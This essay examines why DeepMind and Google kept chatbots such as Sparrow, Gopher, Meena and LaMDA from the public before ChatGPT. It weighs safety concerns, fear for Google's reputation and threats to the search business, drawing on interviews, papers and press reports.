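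But OpenAI launched a chatbot with similar faults, so the companies must also have had different standards for what was good enough to release. On launch day, VentureBeat reported that Sam Altman had called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release". One user had already got it to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. According to *Book review*, a summary of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had rushed the launch because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, was about to release something similar. OpenAI wanted the public to help find faults, which DeepMind had paid participants to do.

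Sparrow's unreadiness is a weaker explanation for why DeepMind didn't let even outside researchers use it. Researchers could have tested it knowing that it was unreliable, as OpenAI's partners had done with GPT-2. DeepMind published the 200 conversations it had checked for accuracy, so it was willing to let outsiders see Sparrow's mistakes. Hassabis's interest in a private beta also suggests that a small test was technically feasible.

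Sparrow was also unready partly because DeepMind had not set out to make a product, and called it a "research model and proof of concept". Glaese and colleagues chose to work on dialogue partly because they hoped people would one day supervise advanced AI by discussing its behaviour with it. This goal gave them good reasons to study rules and evidence, but little reason to teach Sparrow to write essays or to make it cheap to run. Sparrow may not have been DeepMind's only candidate for a product, since a former engineer there says the company had built another chatbot, LMChat, about a year before ChatGPT.

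## Did concern about safety keep DeepMind's models in the lab?

Sparrow's faults were a good reason not to release it to the public, but people at DeepMind had worried about AI long before they had a chatbot. If that worry was the main reason for their restraint, they would have been slow to release even a good chatbot.

### The founders' early fears

Alan Eustace, who led the Google team that scouted DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis had talked about the dangers of AI from their first conversation. Hassabis wanted to understand the long-term effects before anyone had invented the technology. He later turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical red lines as a condition of the sale. Google also reportedly agreed to an independent ethics board, but Hassabis would not tell TIME whether it existed, saying it was "all confidential".

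Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he believes Hassabis sincerely cares about safety, and that all the early AI laboratories began with people warning that they mustn't destroy humanity. One of Hassabis's own warnings helped bring about OpenAI. Elon Musk had told him that people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that his AI could build a rocket and follow them. Musk decided he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and then helped found OpenAI.

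The founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI said they feared AI, so fear alone can't explain why DeepMind held back and OpenAI didn't. Hassabis wanted scientists to understand the technology before it spread, while OpenAI came to think that the public could help find its faults.

### The 21 risks

DeepMind published its most detailed account of the dangers alongside Gopher in December 2021. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six areas. For each risk, they made up an example conversation and noted whether the harm had already happened or was only expected. They started work in autumn 2020, around the time DeepMind trained Gopher, and finished in summer 2021. All 23 of them had positions at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving and Mia Glaese, who later worked on Sparrow.

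They did not rate how much keeping a model private would help, but for most areas this is easy to work out. The last column of the table gives the likely effect.

| Area | Risks | Example | Effect of keeping a model private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Assuming that every family has a mother, a father and a child | Prevents harm to the public |
| Information hazards | 3 | Revealing private details from the training text | Prevents most leaks |
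| Misinformation | 3 | Giving bad medical or legal advice | Prevents harm to the public |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Writing personalised scams | Helps until criminals can get a similar model elsewhere |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | Seeming so human that people trust it too much | Prevents harm to the public |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Benefiting some groups much more than others | Avoids some harms but makes unequal access worse |

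Weidinger and colleagues suggested limiting who could use a model and for what, alongside other remedies such as removing private information from the training text. They didn't recommend for or against releasing any particular model, and they left out the benefits, which they said a full ethical evaluation would have to include. They left it to future research to determine when a model is "fair enough". DeepMind's managers could have used the paper to explain why they were being careful, but it gave them no standard for deciding when a model was safe to release.

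The paper also excluded superintelligence and other dangers that depended on abilities several years away. Hassabis talks about these dangers most. He told Perrigo, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), that his two main worries were people using powerful AI to do harm and AI systems escaping human control. Gopher, which did slightly worse than chance on high-school mathematics, was too weak to escape human control. The practical reasons to keep it private were the risks of prejudice, false information and scams.

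In their writing at the time, DeepMind's researchers seemed to favour releasing models gradually. In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues argued that developers could deal with many harms later, when adapting a model for a particular use, and mentioned controlled or staged release as one way to do this. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but DeepMind never announced a first stage for Gopher.

### What Hassabis said before and after ChatGPT

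The best evidence of Hassabis's views before ChatGPT's launch is an interview he gave a few weeks earlier, in November 2022. TIME published it on 12 January 2023 as *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, referring to Facebook's old motto. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

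Perrigo, who conducted the interview, dates both remarks to November. The article also discusses ChatGPT and the plan for a private beta of Sparrow, so Hassabis may have made some of his other comments after ChatGPT launched. By January, DeepMind had a reason to present its slowness as a choice. The November remarks are more convincing because he made them before DeepMind had that reason.

A sceptical forum user warned in *Linkpost TIME article*, a post that quotes the interview at length, that most business people see press interviews as an easy way to calm the public without doing anything. The warning is fair for the November remarks too, since DeepMind had no launch planned and gave up nothing by urging caution. But the remarks show that Hassabis was already making the argument before OpenAI beat him to a popular chatbot.

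Hassabis made his best-known statement on the subject much later, in a 2025 interview with the Guardian, reposted by Fanatical Futurist as *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). He said that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", and that he would have liked to do more work like AlphaFold first, and maybe cure cancer.

He explained what he meant in *The hardest problem AI ever solved*, a 2026 video interview with Cleo Abram. Ideally, he said, the world's best scientists would have worked together, as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step on the way to general intelligence. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have given people new medicines, materials and sources of energy.

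This view is partly about safety and partly about which research is worth doing. In February 2023, Hassabis told Fulterer that his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant the solution to language was. Someone who felt that way might not have pursued chatbots even if he had thought them harmless.

Hassabis also gave Abram an explanation that has little to do with safety. He said that people who build a system are very aware of its flaws and don't realise that the public will find it useful anyway. He included OpenAI, which hadn't expected ChatGPT to become so popular. If he is right, DeepMind misjudged how much people would want a chatbot that sometimes made things up.

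He now also sees advantages in releasing models widely. He told Abram that however good a company's own testing is, it can't fully understand its systems until millions of people have tested them. He also thought it was probably better for society to get used to AI in small steps than to face general intelligence all at once. OpenAI could have used both arguments in 2022 for launching ChatGPT when it did.

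In recent years Hassabis has talked more about competition between companies and countries. In February 2025 he said that the more AI turns into a race, the harder it becomes to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a remedy that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. Companies would give a new standards body access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. This would be voluntary at first. If the tests worked well, companies would have to pass them before deploying such models in the United States.

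Thirty days is short compared with the year that passed before DeepMind described Gopher, though the two periods aren't directly comparable because the proposal is for outside testing on top of companies' own. Still, Hassabis is no longer asking companies to keep finished models in the lab for years. He may have changed his mind about what safety requires, or he may think a month is all he can get while companies are racing each other.

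### What power did the safety staff have?

Hassabis's opinions don't show how DeepMind made its decisions. The company had an internal ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Members came from all parts of the company and, according to The Next Web (2023), included ethicists, safety experts, security specialists, policy staff, engineers and machine-learning researchers.

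Ibrahim told TIME that the committee met regularly and sent any disagreements to DeepMind's executives for a final decision. Its safety experts could therefore object to a project but not veto it. Neither Ibrahim nor Hassabis gave TIME an example of the committee stopping or delaying a model. Hassabis described only one case, the debate over Chinchilla, which ended in publication.

TIME also asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's or if someone crossed the red lines. "We haven't had that issue yet," Ibrahim replied. If that was accurate, Google had not tried to release a model against DeepMind's objections by the time of the interview. That may be because the committee worked well, or because nobody at Google wanted DeepMind's models.

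Irving's remark about Sparrow's biases and flaws is the clearest public statement from a safety researcher about a particular model. It shows that he agreed with holding Sparrow back, but it doesn't show that safety staff made the decision or that anyone had wanted to launch it and lost the argument.

Later events suggest that the company could set aside its ethical commitments. In 2014 Google promised that the military would not use DeepMind's AI, but by 2025 it was selling services that included it to the American and Israeli armed forces, as Perrigo pointed out. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, and said that the world had become more dangerous and the technology more widely available. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls sending Hassabis an ethics proposal, which he passed to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon.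 Neither case was about releasing a language model, and both came after the merger with Brain, so they are weak evidence of how much influence the safety staff had in 2021.

### Why did DeepMind publish Chinchilla?

DeepMind's caution about products clearly did not extend to methods, since it published the Chinchilla recipe for any competitor to use.

Hassabis told TIME that the ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might use the findings to release more powerful models without proper safeguards. He said one reason for publishing anyway was that "we weren't the only people to know". A company interested only in profit would have considered whether publishing gave away an advantage, but would have had no reason to ask whether it was ethical.

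Other companies may have discovered the same thing and kept quiet, so it is hard to check who else knew. Judging by the models they had published, most other laboratories either didn't know or hadn't acted on it. Even PaLM, which Google announced a few days after the Chinchilla paper appeared, was far larger than it would have been under the Chinchilla method. But other laboratories could have worked it out, because the pattern showed up in fairly small models and OpenAI had published the flawed advice. Keeping Chinchilla secret would probably have delayed competitors by months rather than years.

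Some people who worried about AI thought even that would have been worthwhile. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting on a forum as So8res, praised DeepMind for not making general intelligence seem exciting. He wrote that DeepMind had been a leading source of hype from about 2013 to 2016 but had since become quieter. He thought it could have promoted AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft II, much more than it did. He argued that staying quiet probably hurt DeepMind in the race with other companies but was good for the world because it drew less money and attention to the technology. For the same reason, he was sad to see DeepMind publish Chinchilla.

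Soares mentioned GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, so he was writing after ChatGPT had shown how much attention a chatbot could attract. He was also guessing at DeepMind's motives, and admitted that the company might have received less publicity simply because it did less work on language models and its results were harder to hype.

DeepMind's defenders can reply that publishing a method carries different risks from deploying a model. A scammer could misuse a public chatbot within minutes, but to misuse the Chinchilla paper they would have needed more than a trillion tokens of text and enough chips to train a very large model. Only a few organisations had those, and each could add its own safeguards before releasing anything. The finding also helped with one of the 21 risks, the environmental harm from running language models, because a smaller model uses less energy per answer.

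DeepMind could not withdraw Chinchilla's method after publishing it, whereas it could have ended a small test of Sparrow at any time. Hassabis later made a similar point about open-source models, saying "there's no pulling it back", according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on the interview.

DeepMind's choices fit the narrower worries in the risk paper better than Hassabis's larger ones. Withholding the models prevented them from giving people biased answers, bad advice or help with fraud, and publishing the method caused those harms only indirectly. The choices make much less sense if the main danger was a race to build AI that nobody could control, because publishing Chinchilla helped everyone in that race, while a test of Sparrow with a few hundred researchers would hardly have affected it.

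Hassabis already had doubts about open publication when he spoke to TIME. He said laboratories had to start thinking about "freeloaders", people who read published research without contributing any, and that these included nation states. DeepMind became more restrictive after 2023, possibly for safety, but a company would also have commercial reasons to stop freeloaders from using its research. By January 2026, a decline in open research was one of the things slowing AI down, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Hassabis told Semafor that slower progress "may be a good thing".

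### Telling safety from commercial caution

A company worried about harm and a company worried about its profits would both have kept a faulty chatbot from the public, but they would have behaved differently in other ways.

If DeepMind was concerned with safety, it should have been willing to release valuable work that carried little risk, as it did with AlphaFold. Hassabis told Abram that the usual plan would have been to let scientists send in proteins and wait for predictions. In a 2021 meeting, he worked out on his phone that DeepMind could predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins within a year, and suggested putting them in a free database instead. DeepMind therefore gave away one valuable system in the same year that it kept Gopher private. A purely commercial laboratory would more likely have charged drug companies for the predictions. But a company that cared only about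 its reputation might have made the same two choices, because a protein database, unlike a language model, can't produce insults or legal advice.

If concern for safety kept DeepMind's models in the lab, we would also expect DeepMind to be open about their faults, and it was. Its researchers reported Gopher's false answers, how often Sparrow broke its rules, and that training had made Sparrow more biased. A company preparing to sell a chatbot would have had good reason to keep such results quiet. But DeepMind may also have published them because academics are supposed to report their failures, and much of DeepMind worked like a university department.

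The lack of access for outside researchers counts against the safety explanation, since a supervised test would have put the public in very little danger. A company worried about harm might still refuse such a test, for instance because it feared a leak or didn't want to spend staff time on it, but then safety would not be its only reason.

Safety and commercial motives should be easiest to tell apart when holding back a model starts to lose a company customers and prestige. A company concerned about safety should accept some of that loss, while one with commercial reasons should launch once waiting hurts its business more than launching would. DeepMind hardly had to make that choice before November 2022, because Google paid for its research and the lab had no chatbot customers to lose and believed it was well ahead of OpenAI.

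## Did Google hold chatbots back to protect its reputation and its search business?

Google had much more to lose from a bad chatbot than DeepMind did, because its search engine earned most of Alphabet's money and people used it because they trusted the results. Google's researchers had built two chatbots, Meena and its successor LaMDA, and some of the researchers repeatedly asked to release them. Former employees have described those requests and how Google responded, so outsiders know more about Google's reasons than about DeepMind's.

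### How Google turned down Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project around 2018 because he wanted to build a chatbot that talked more like a person. Google described it in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, introduced a new score for it, the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. People read each reply and decided whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Answering "I love tennis" with "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because the same reply would fit dozens of other conversations. The score is the average of the two percentages:

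SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % of replies that are specific) / 2

Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual competition four years in a row, scored 56%, MIT Technology Review reported. Raters could mark down a reply that looked factually wrong, but the score didn't measure accuracy separately or count offensive remarks. The results showed that Meena was good at small talk, but they were little evidence of whether it was safe for public use.

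Google gave its first reason for holding back when it announced Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) said Google would not release an outside demonstration for now because of difficulties with safety and bias. They added that Google might share the model itself in the coming months to help other researchers, but it never did.

Meena's team privately wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business in March 2023. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted these principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone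 project. A Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and said they had barred a wider release for "various reasons over the years", which he didn't list.

### LaMDA and the departure of its creators

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers.

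They asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant and later asked for a public demonstration. More than 500 million people a month were using Assistant, mostly for simple things like checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives wouldn't open it to the public. At least once, executives said the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness.

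In May 2021 Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference with two recorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. The recordings let Google show the technology without risking LaMDA saying something embarrassing on stage.

De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which opened its chatbots to the public the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Both declined to speak to the Journal, so most of the detail about their requests comes from unnamed colleagues. But their resignations and the launch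 of a chatbot so soon afterwards support the account.

Their later careers make it harder to attribute their departure simply to a bad decision by Google. Google spent $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought Shazeer back to help lead its Gemini models, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*.

Google reportedly considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it. In August it opened its AI Test Kitchen app, where users could try LaMDA in three set activities but couldn't have the open-ended conversations that ChatGPT would soon offer. This cautious release came more than two and a half years after Google had announced Meena.

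### The fear of embarrassment

Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and worries about public relations were the main things holding Google's chatbot back. Microsoft had put Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users got it to express support for Hitler within a day. Nemade said Google's leaders always had PR in mind, whereas OpenAI mostly didn't care about it.

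Nemade is a good witness for 2020 because he managed the product and co-wrote the Meena paper. He is less reliable on the later refusals, since he had stopped working on the chatbot by then. He may also have been too optimistic about a product he had wanted to launch. His two explanations, the AI Principles and PR, could both be true. Leaders may have given the principles as the official reason while worrying more about bad press, or they may have thought an offensive chatbot would be both wrong and embarrassing.

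Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said in December 2020 that the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of language models and for complaining to colleagues about being asked to. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. It dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, early in 2021. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, later admitted that the affair had damaged its reputation.

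After that, offensive output from LaMDA would have looked like proof that Gebru was right. But Google had already ruled out a demonstration of Meena in January 2020, so the dispute can at most have added to its caution. Google still promoted LaMDA in May 2021, a week after promising to double the size of its AI ethics group.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, embarrassed the company in a different way by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Journal that Google had dropped the May 2022 release after his conclusions caused controversy internally. He later published his conversations with LaMDA, and Google fired him. Google said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules.

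The claim about the cancelled release rests on Lemoine's word, and he had a reason to exaggerate his part in it. The timing is plausible, because executives could have known about his views before the public did. But within months of the scandal, Google opened AI Test Kitchen, which let members of the public talk to LaMDA. Google would probably have waited longer if fear of another scandal had been decisive.

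The most direct evidence comes from a staff meeting in December 2022, about a week after large numbers of people had started using ChatGPT. An employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. According to Entrepreneur, Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) also quotes him joking that an unsure chatbot might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs.

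Dean and Pichai wanted to reassure employees who thought Google was falling behind, so they had a reason to make its slowness sound deliberate. But Dean could have done that by talking only about protecting users. His admission that Google was also protecting its reputation is more believable because it was less flattering. Nemade had independently made a similar point that month in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, saying that Google thinks a lot about its reputation and tends to be conservative.

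Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Dean told the same meeting Google had so far used language models "under the covers", meaning inside products where people didn't see them directly. A company worried about its reputation would behave this way, because a model that misreads a search query only makes the list of links slightly worse, while users would post screenshots of a chatbot praising Hitler.

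A company worried about safety would also behave this way, since hidden uses give a model fewer chances to do harm. Some employees thought this was the real reason. In The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), they said Google had been wary of the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked at Google for a decade, took a similar view when he resigned in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had been a responsible steward of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot in its search engine. Having resigned, he had little need to please Google, but he also wasn't one of the executives who had turned LaMDA down.

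Concerns about reputation and safety often lead to the same decision, and Google's leaders may not have separated them. But a limited test for outside researchers would risk Google's reputation more than anyone's safety, because the researchers are unlikely to be harmed by a chatbot's mistakes but can publish them. Google's refusal of such a test suggests that it was worried about its reputation as well as its users.

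### The threat to search

A chatbot could cost Google money in two ways. Its bad answers could make people trust Google's search results less, or it could answer questions so well that people no longer clicked on advertisements. Making the chatbot more accurate would ease the first fear, which is about reputation, but make the second worse.

The Journal's sources often didn't distinguish between these fears. Current and former employees said executives worried that public demonstrations could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

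TheWrap argued in December 2022 that Google held back because it feared losing clicks. The ads beside search results are hard to fit into a conversation, so even a perfectly accurate chatbot would be a problem for Google's advertising business. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, compared Google's position to the "innovator's dilemma", in which a successful company neglects a new technology because it threatens the company's existing profitable business. This is a good argument about Google's incentives, but Levie was an outsider and had no part in the decisions about LaMDA.

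Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, is the named source best placed to know. He said years later that LaMDA was "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and that he and others had been desperate to launch it, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He recalled that about half the people at Google said it would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business, while the other half thought it was the future of search.

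ITPro wrongly placed Suleyman at Google when ChatGPT launched. He had left in early 2022 to found Inflection AI, which built a rival chatbot, so he couldn't have seen what Google decided later that year. By the time he gave this account, he was running AI at Microsoft, Google's competitor in search, and it suited him to describe Google as slow and himself as farsighted. His account still shows that people inside Google raised the threat to search before ChatGPT. But he attributed that worry, along with two about quality, to sceptical colleagues in general, and he didn't say that Pichai or anyone else had blocked LaMDA to protect advertising.

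We can judge the two motives better by looking at what Google refused. The last two columns of the table give the likely risks of each use of LaMDA.

| Use of LaMDA | What Google did before ChatGPT | Risk to reputation | Risk to search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside researchers | Refused | Moderate, if they published bad replies | Almost none |
| Open public demonstration | Refused, then offered three restricted activities | High | Low at first, higher if people liked it |
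| Google Assistant | Ran internal experiments | High, with 500 million monthly users | Some, if people asked it instead of searching |
| Written answers in search results | Ran internal demonstrations from early 2022 | High | High |

Google refused to give researchers access to its models, even though a few hundred of them would hardly have affected the number of clicks on search results. Fear for its reputation explains this much better than a wish to protect its advertising. Google was also working on search products with generated answers, the use that threatened advertising most. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating such products internally since early 2022. She had an interest in showing that ChatGPT hadn't caught Google unprepared, but a company determined to suppress the idea wouldn't have built them.

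Google had also put direct answers above its links for years, in boxes called featured snippets, which saved people some clicks. A chatbot would have gone much further, but Google was clearly willing to give up some visits to web pages to make search more convenient.

#### Running costs and publishers

Running a chatbot also costs more than running an ordinary search. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, so it needed about 274 billion operations per token. In its basic form it wrote 16 possible replies and kept the best, which took about 4.4 trillion operations for each token the user saw, roughly four times as many as the full version of Sparrow. Google could have reduced this by having it write fewer replies or by using a smaller model.

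The cost of running a chatbot would matter a great deal to a company that answers billions of searches a day for free. But it wouldn't have been an obstacle to a small test, and Nemade, Suleyman and Dean didn't mention it when they explained why Google had held back. Cost is more likely to have influenced how Google planned to put a chatbot into search than whether it let anyone outside try LaMDA.

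Google also worried about how chatbots would affect publishers. Its search results depend on other people's websites, and many of those sites need visitors from Google to make money. A chatbot that summarises a page gives people less reason to visit it. Google had been arguing with news companies over traffic for years. Executives said internally that generated answers must not upset website owners, and that linking to sources was one way to avoid doing so. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, said publicly in February 2023 that Google had been very careful about this.

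The evidence about publishers dates from after ChatGPT's release, when Google was designing search features for launch. Concern about publishers is a reason to show links, which Google could have added without keeping LaMDA private. It doesn't apply to a chatbot playing a character, as LaMDA did when it spoke as Pluto.

### Did Google judge chatbots by the wrong standard?

Dean gave a fuller explanation in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said many employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch while stuck at home during the pandemic. But Google looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", where the ideal is to be right every time, and chatbots fell far short of that. They could also be offensive. He said Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful they could be for things people wouldn't ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising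 a text.

People have since shortened this to a claim that Google's chatbot was no better than search. Jay traces that wording to a post by an engineer at the image-generation company Midjourney, who was recalling an old interview with Dean. In the interview with Patel, Dean instead said that the chatbot wasn't accurate enough for search and that Google had underestimated its other uses. The shortened claim implies that the chatbot had little to offer, but Dean was describing a useful product that Google had misjudged.

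Dean was Google's chief scientist at the time and had reasons to defend the company. He called its path "not a bad path to have taken" and said only that "maybe" it should have released a chatbot earlier. He also didn't mention the threat to advertising, which a serving executive would be unlikely to raise. But he admitted a mistake close to the one Hassabis described, in which developers see a system's flaws so clearly that they miss how useful other people will find it.

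Dean's explanation can't apply to everyone at Google. De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues for years that chatbots would change how people used computers. Nemade's team had listed possible products unrelated to search, including characters in video games and a bot that would phone you to get you out of an awkward situation. So management had heard about other uses, but either didn't believe in them or didn't think they were worth the risk.

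When Google finally launched a chatbot, it tried to avoid comparisons with search. In March 2023 the head of Bard told employees that Bard was a "collaborative A.I. service" and "not search", according to Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. Google could have described LaMDA the same way two years earlier.

### Was LaMDA only a prototype?

Google's answer to its critics is that LaMDA wasn't ready. A spokesman told the Journal that De Freitas and Shazeer's work was interesting, but that a research prototype is still far from something people can depend on and use safely every day. He added that Google has to be more thoughtful about releases than smaller startups do.

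The published tests support him. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain how the chatbot chose its replies. It wrote several, threw out any that it predicted would be unsafe and ranked the rest with this formula, where P is the estimated probability that a reply has the quality in question:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

This formula doesn't measure whether a reply is true, so LaMDA also had a research stage. It could query a search system, a calculator and a translator, and use the results to rewrite its draft. In one conversation, its draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false because, by the researchers' dates, her first solo exhibitions came after he had stopped working. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a correct one about her interest in Japanese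 flower arrangement and added a link.

Even with this help, known sources supported only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world. LaMDA gave a link in 65% of the cases that needed one. Paid workers who could use the same search tools did far better. LaMDA's 73.2% and Sparrow's 78% don't show which model was more accurate, because the two teams used different questions and definitions.

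LaMDA improved a lot on safety with training but still did worse than the people it was compared with. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) describes the safety measure as "very early work". The team had developed this measure from Google's AI Principles and tested the model against it, which suggests that the principles weren't just an excuse for holding chatbots back.

People who used later tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Reid compared such models to a child who thinks they have to answer, so they make up something plausible. Bard, which first ran on LaMDA, had the same problem in public. It made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in a demonstration, and in April 2023 it recommended a book on inflation that its supposed author had never written, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot also got facts wrong and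 became hostile in some long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length.

These errors show that Google was right about the technology's faults, but Google launched Bard with those faults, so the errors don't prove that the faults kept LaMDA private. Google told the Journal that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products and that, given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but the invented book suggests that Google had changed its standards at least as much as it had improved the chatbot.

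OpenAI's success made a launch less risky for Google's reputation and more urgent for its business. TheWrap pointed out in December 2022 that ChatGPT would draw much of the criticism and that people would learn from it not to trust everything a chatbot said, which would make them more forgiving of Google. Staying out of the market was also starting to make Google look slow. Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". He was right about that but wrong to predict that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT.

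Google's sudden change of course is therefore weaker evidence for the revenue motive than it first appears. A company protecting its advertising would have launched a chatbot once a competitor threatened search, but a company protecting its reputation might have done the same. Google's earlier refusals to launch are better evidence of its motives. They suggest it held back mainly to protect its reputation and because it had real doubts about safety and accuracy. Fear of losing search revenue probably made executives less eager to find a way around those doubts.

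### How much of this applies to DeepMind?

Meena and LaMDA were Google projects, and Google's managers, applying Google's AI Principles, refused to release them. DeepMind had its own managers and review committee. The people who described the refusals to release LaMDA weren't talking about Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow, so their accounts can't show why DeepMind kept those models private.

The disputes that embarrassed Google affected DeepMind less directly, because Gebru, Mitchell and Lemoine all worked for Google. Gebru left while DeepMind was training Gopher, and her departure may have made people there more nervous about language models. But DeepMind's researchers had already started their study of the 21 risks that autumn, so the dispute didn't prompt their interest in the subject. DeepMind had no advertising business of its own to protect, although the company that funded it did.

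Some of this evidence also applies to DeepMind, which depended on Google to reach the public. If DeepMind had wanted to launch a chatbot, the same executives would have had the same worries about hallucinations, offensive remarks and search. LaMDA's team had better connections to those executives than anyone at DeepMind. It included an inventor of the Transformer, worked with the Assistant team and had Pichai's personal attention, but it still couldn't get approval for a demo open to the public. A DeepMind team would probably have found it at least as hard.

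DeepMind could, however, have run a small research test without Assistant or search. Google refused to give researchers access to LaMDA, so Alphabet would plausibly have objected to such a test too if someone at DeepMind had asked to run one. No such request is known for Sparrow before ChatGPT. The main sign that DeepMind wanted to launch something earlier is a former engineer's account of LMChat.

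## Did DeepMind want to launch a chatbot, and was it allowed to?

There is plenty of evidence that DeepMind's leaders had priorities other than launching a chatbot. There is less evidence that Google, which owns DeepMind, wouldn't let them launch one, and the most specific part of it comes from an engineer who now works for OpenAI.

### The bet on games and science

DeepMind started without a product in mind. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the partners of Peter Thiel, an early investor, eventually wanted to know what the company was going to sell. Hassabis would reply that he was working on the biggest invention in human history, and that it made little sense to ask about products.

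The company's main method was reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Games suit this method because they have clear scores and a computer can play them millions of times. DeepMind began with old Atari games and moved on to Go, which has 361 possible first moves, 360 possible replies, and so on. Too few games between strong players had been recorded to train a really good program, so DeepMind's programs learned by playing against themselves. StarCraft II came later and was closer to real life, because players act continuously and can't see the whole map.

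Around 2017, DeepMind also built Gaia, a simulation of the natural world. Its researchers thought human intelligence had developed through contact with irregular things like trees and grass, and that artificial intelligence might need the same experience, Mallaby explained in UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine Transcript*. But a program that learns by trial and error has to succeed by accident before it can learn, and one in Gaia could try to pick an apple ten million times without earning a reward. DeepMind didn't have enough computing power to overcome this. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017.

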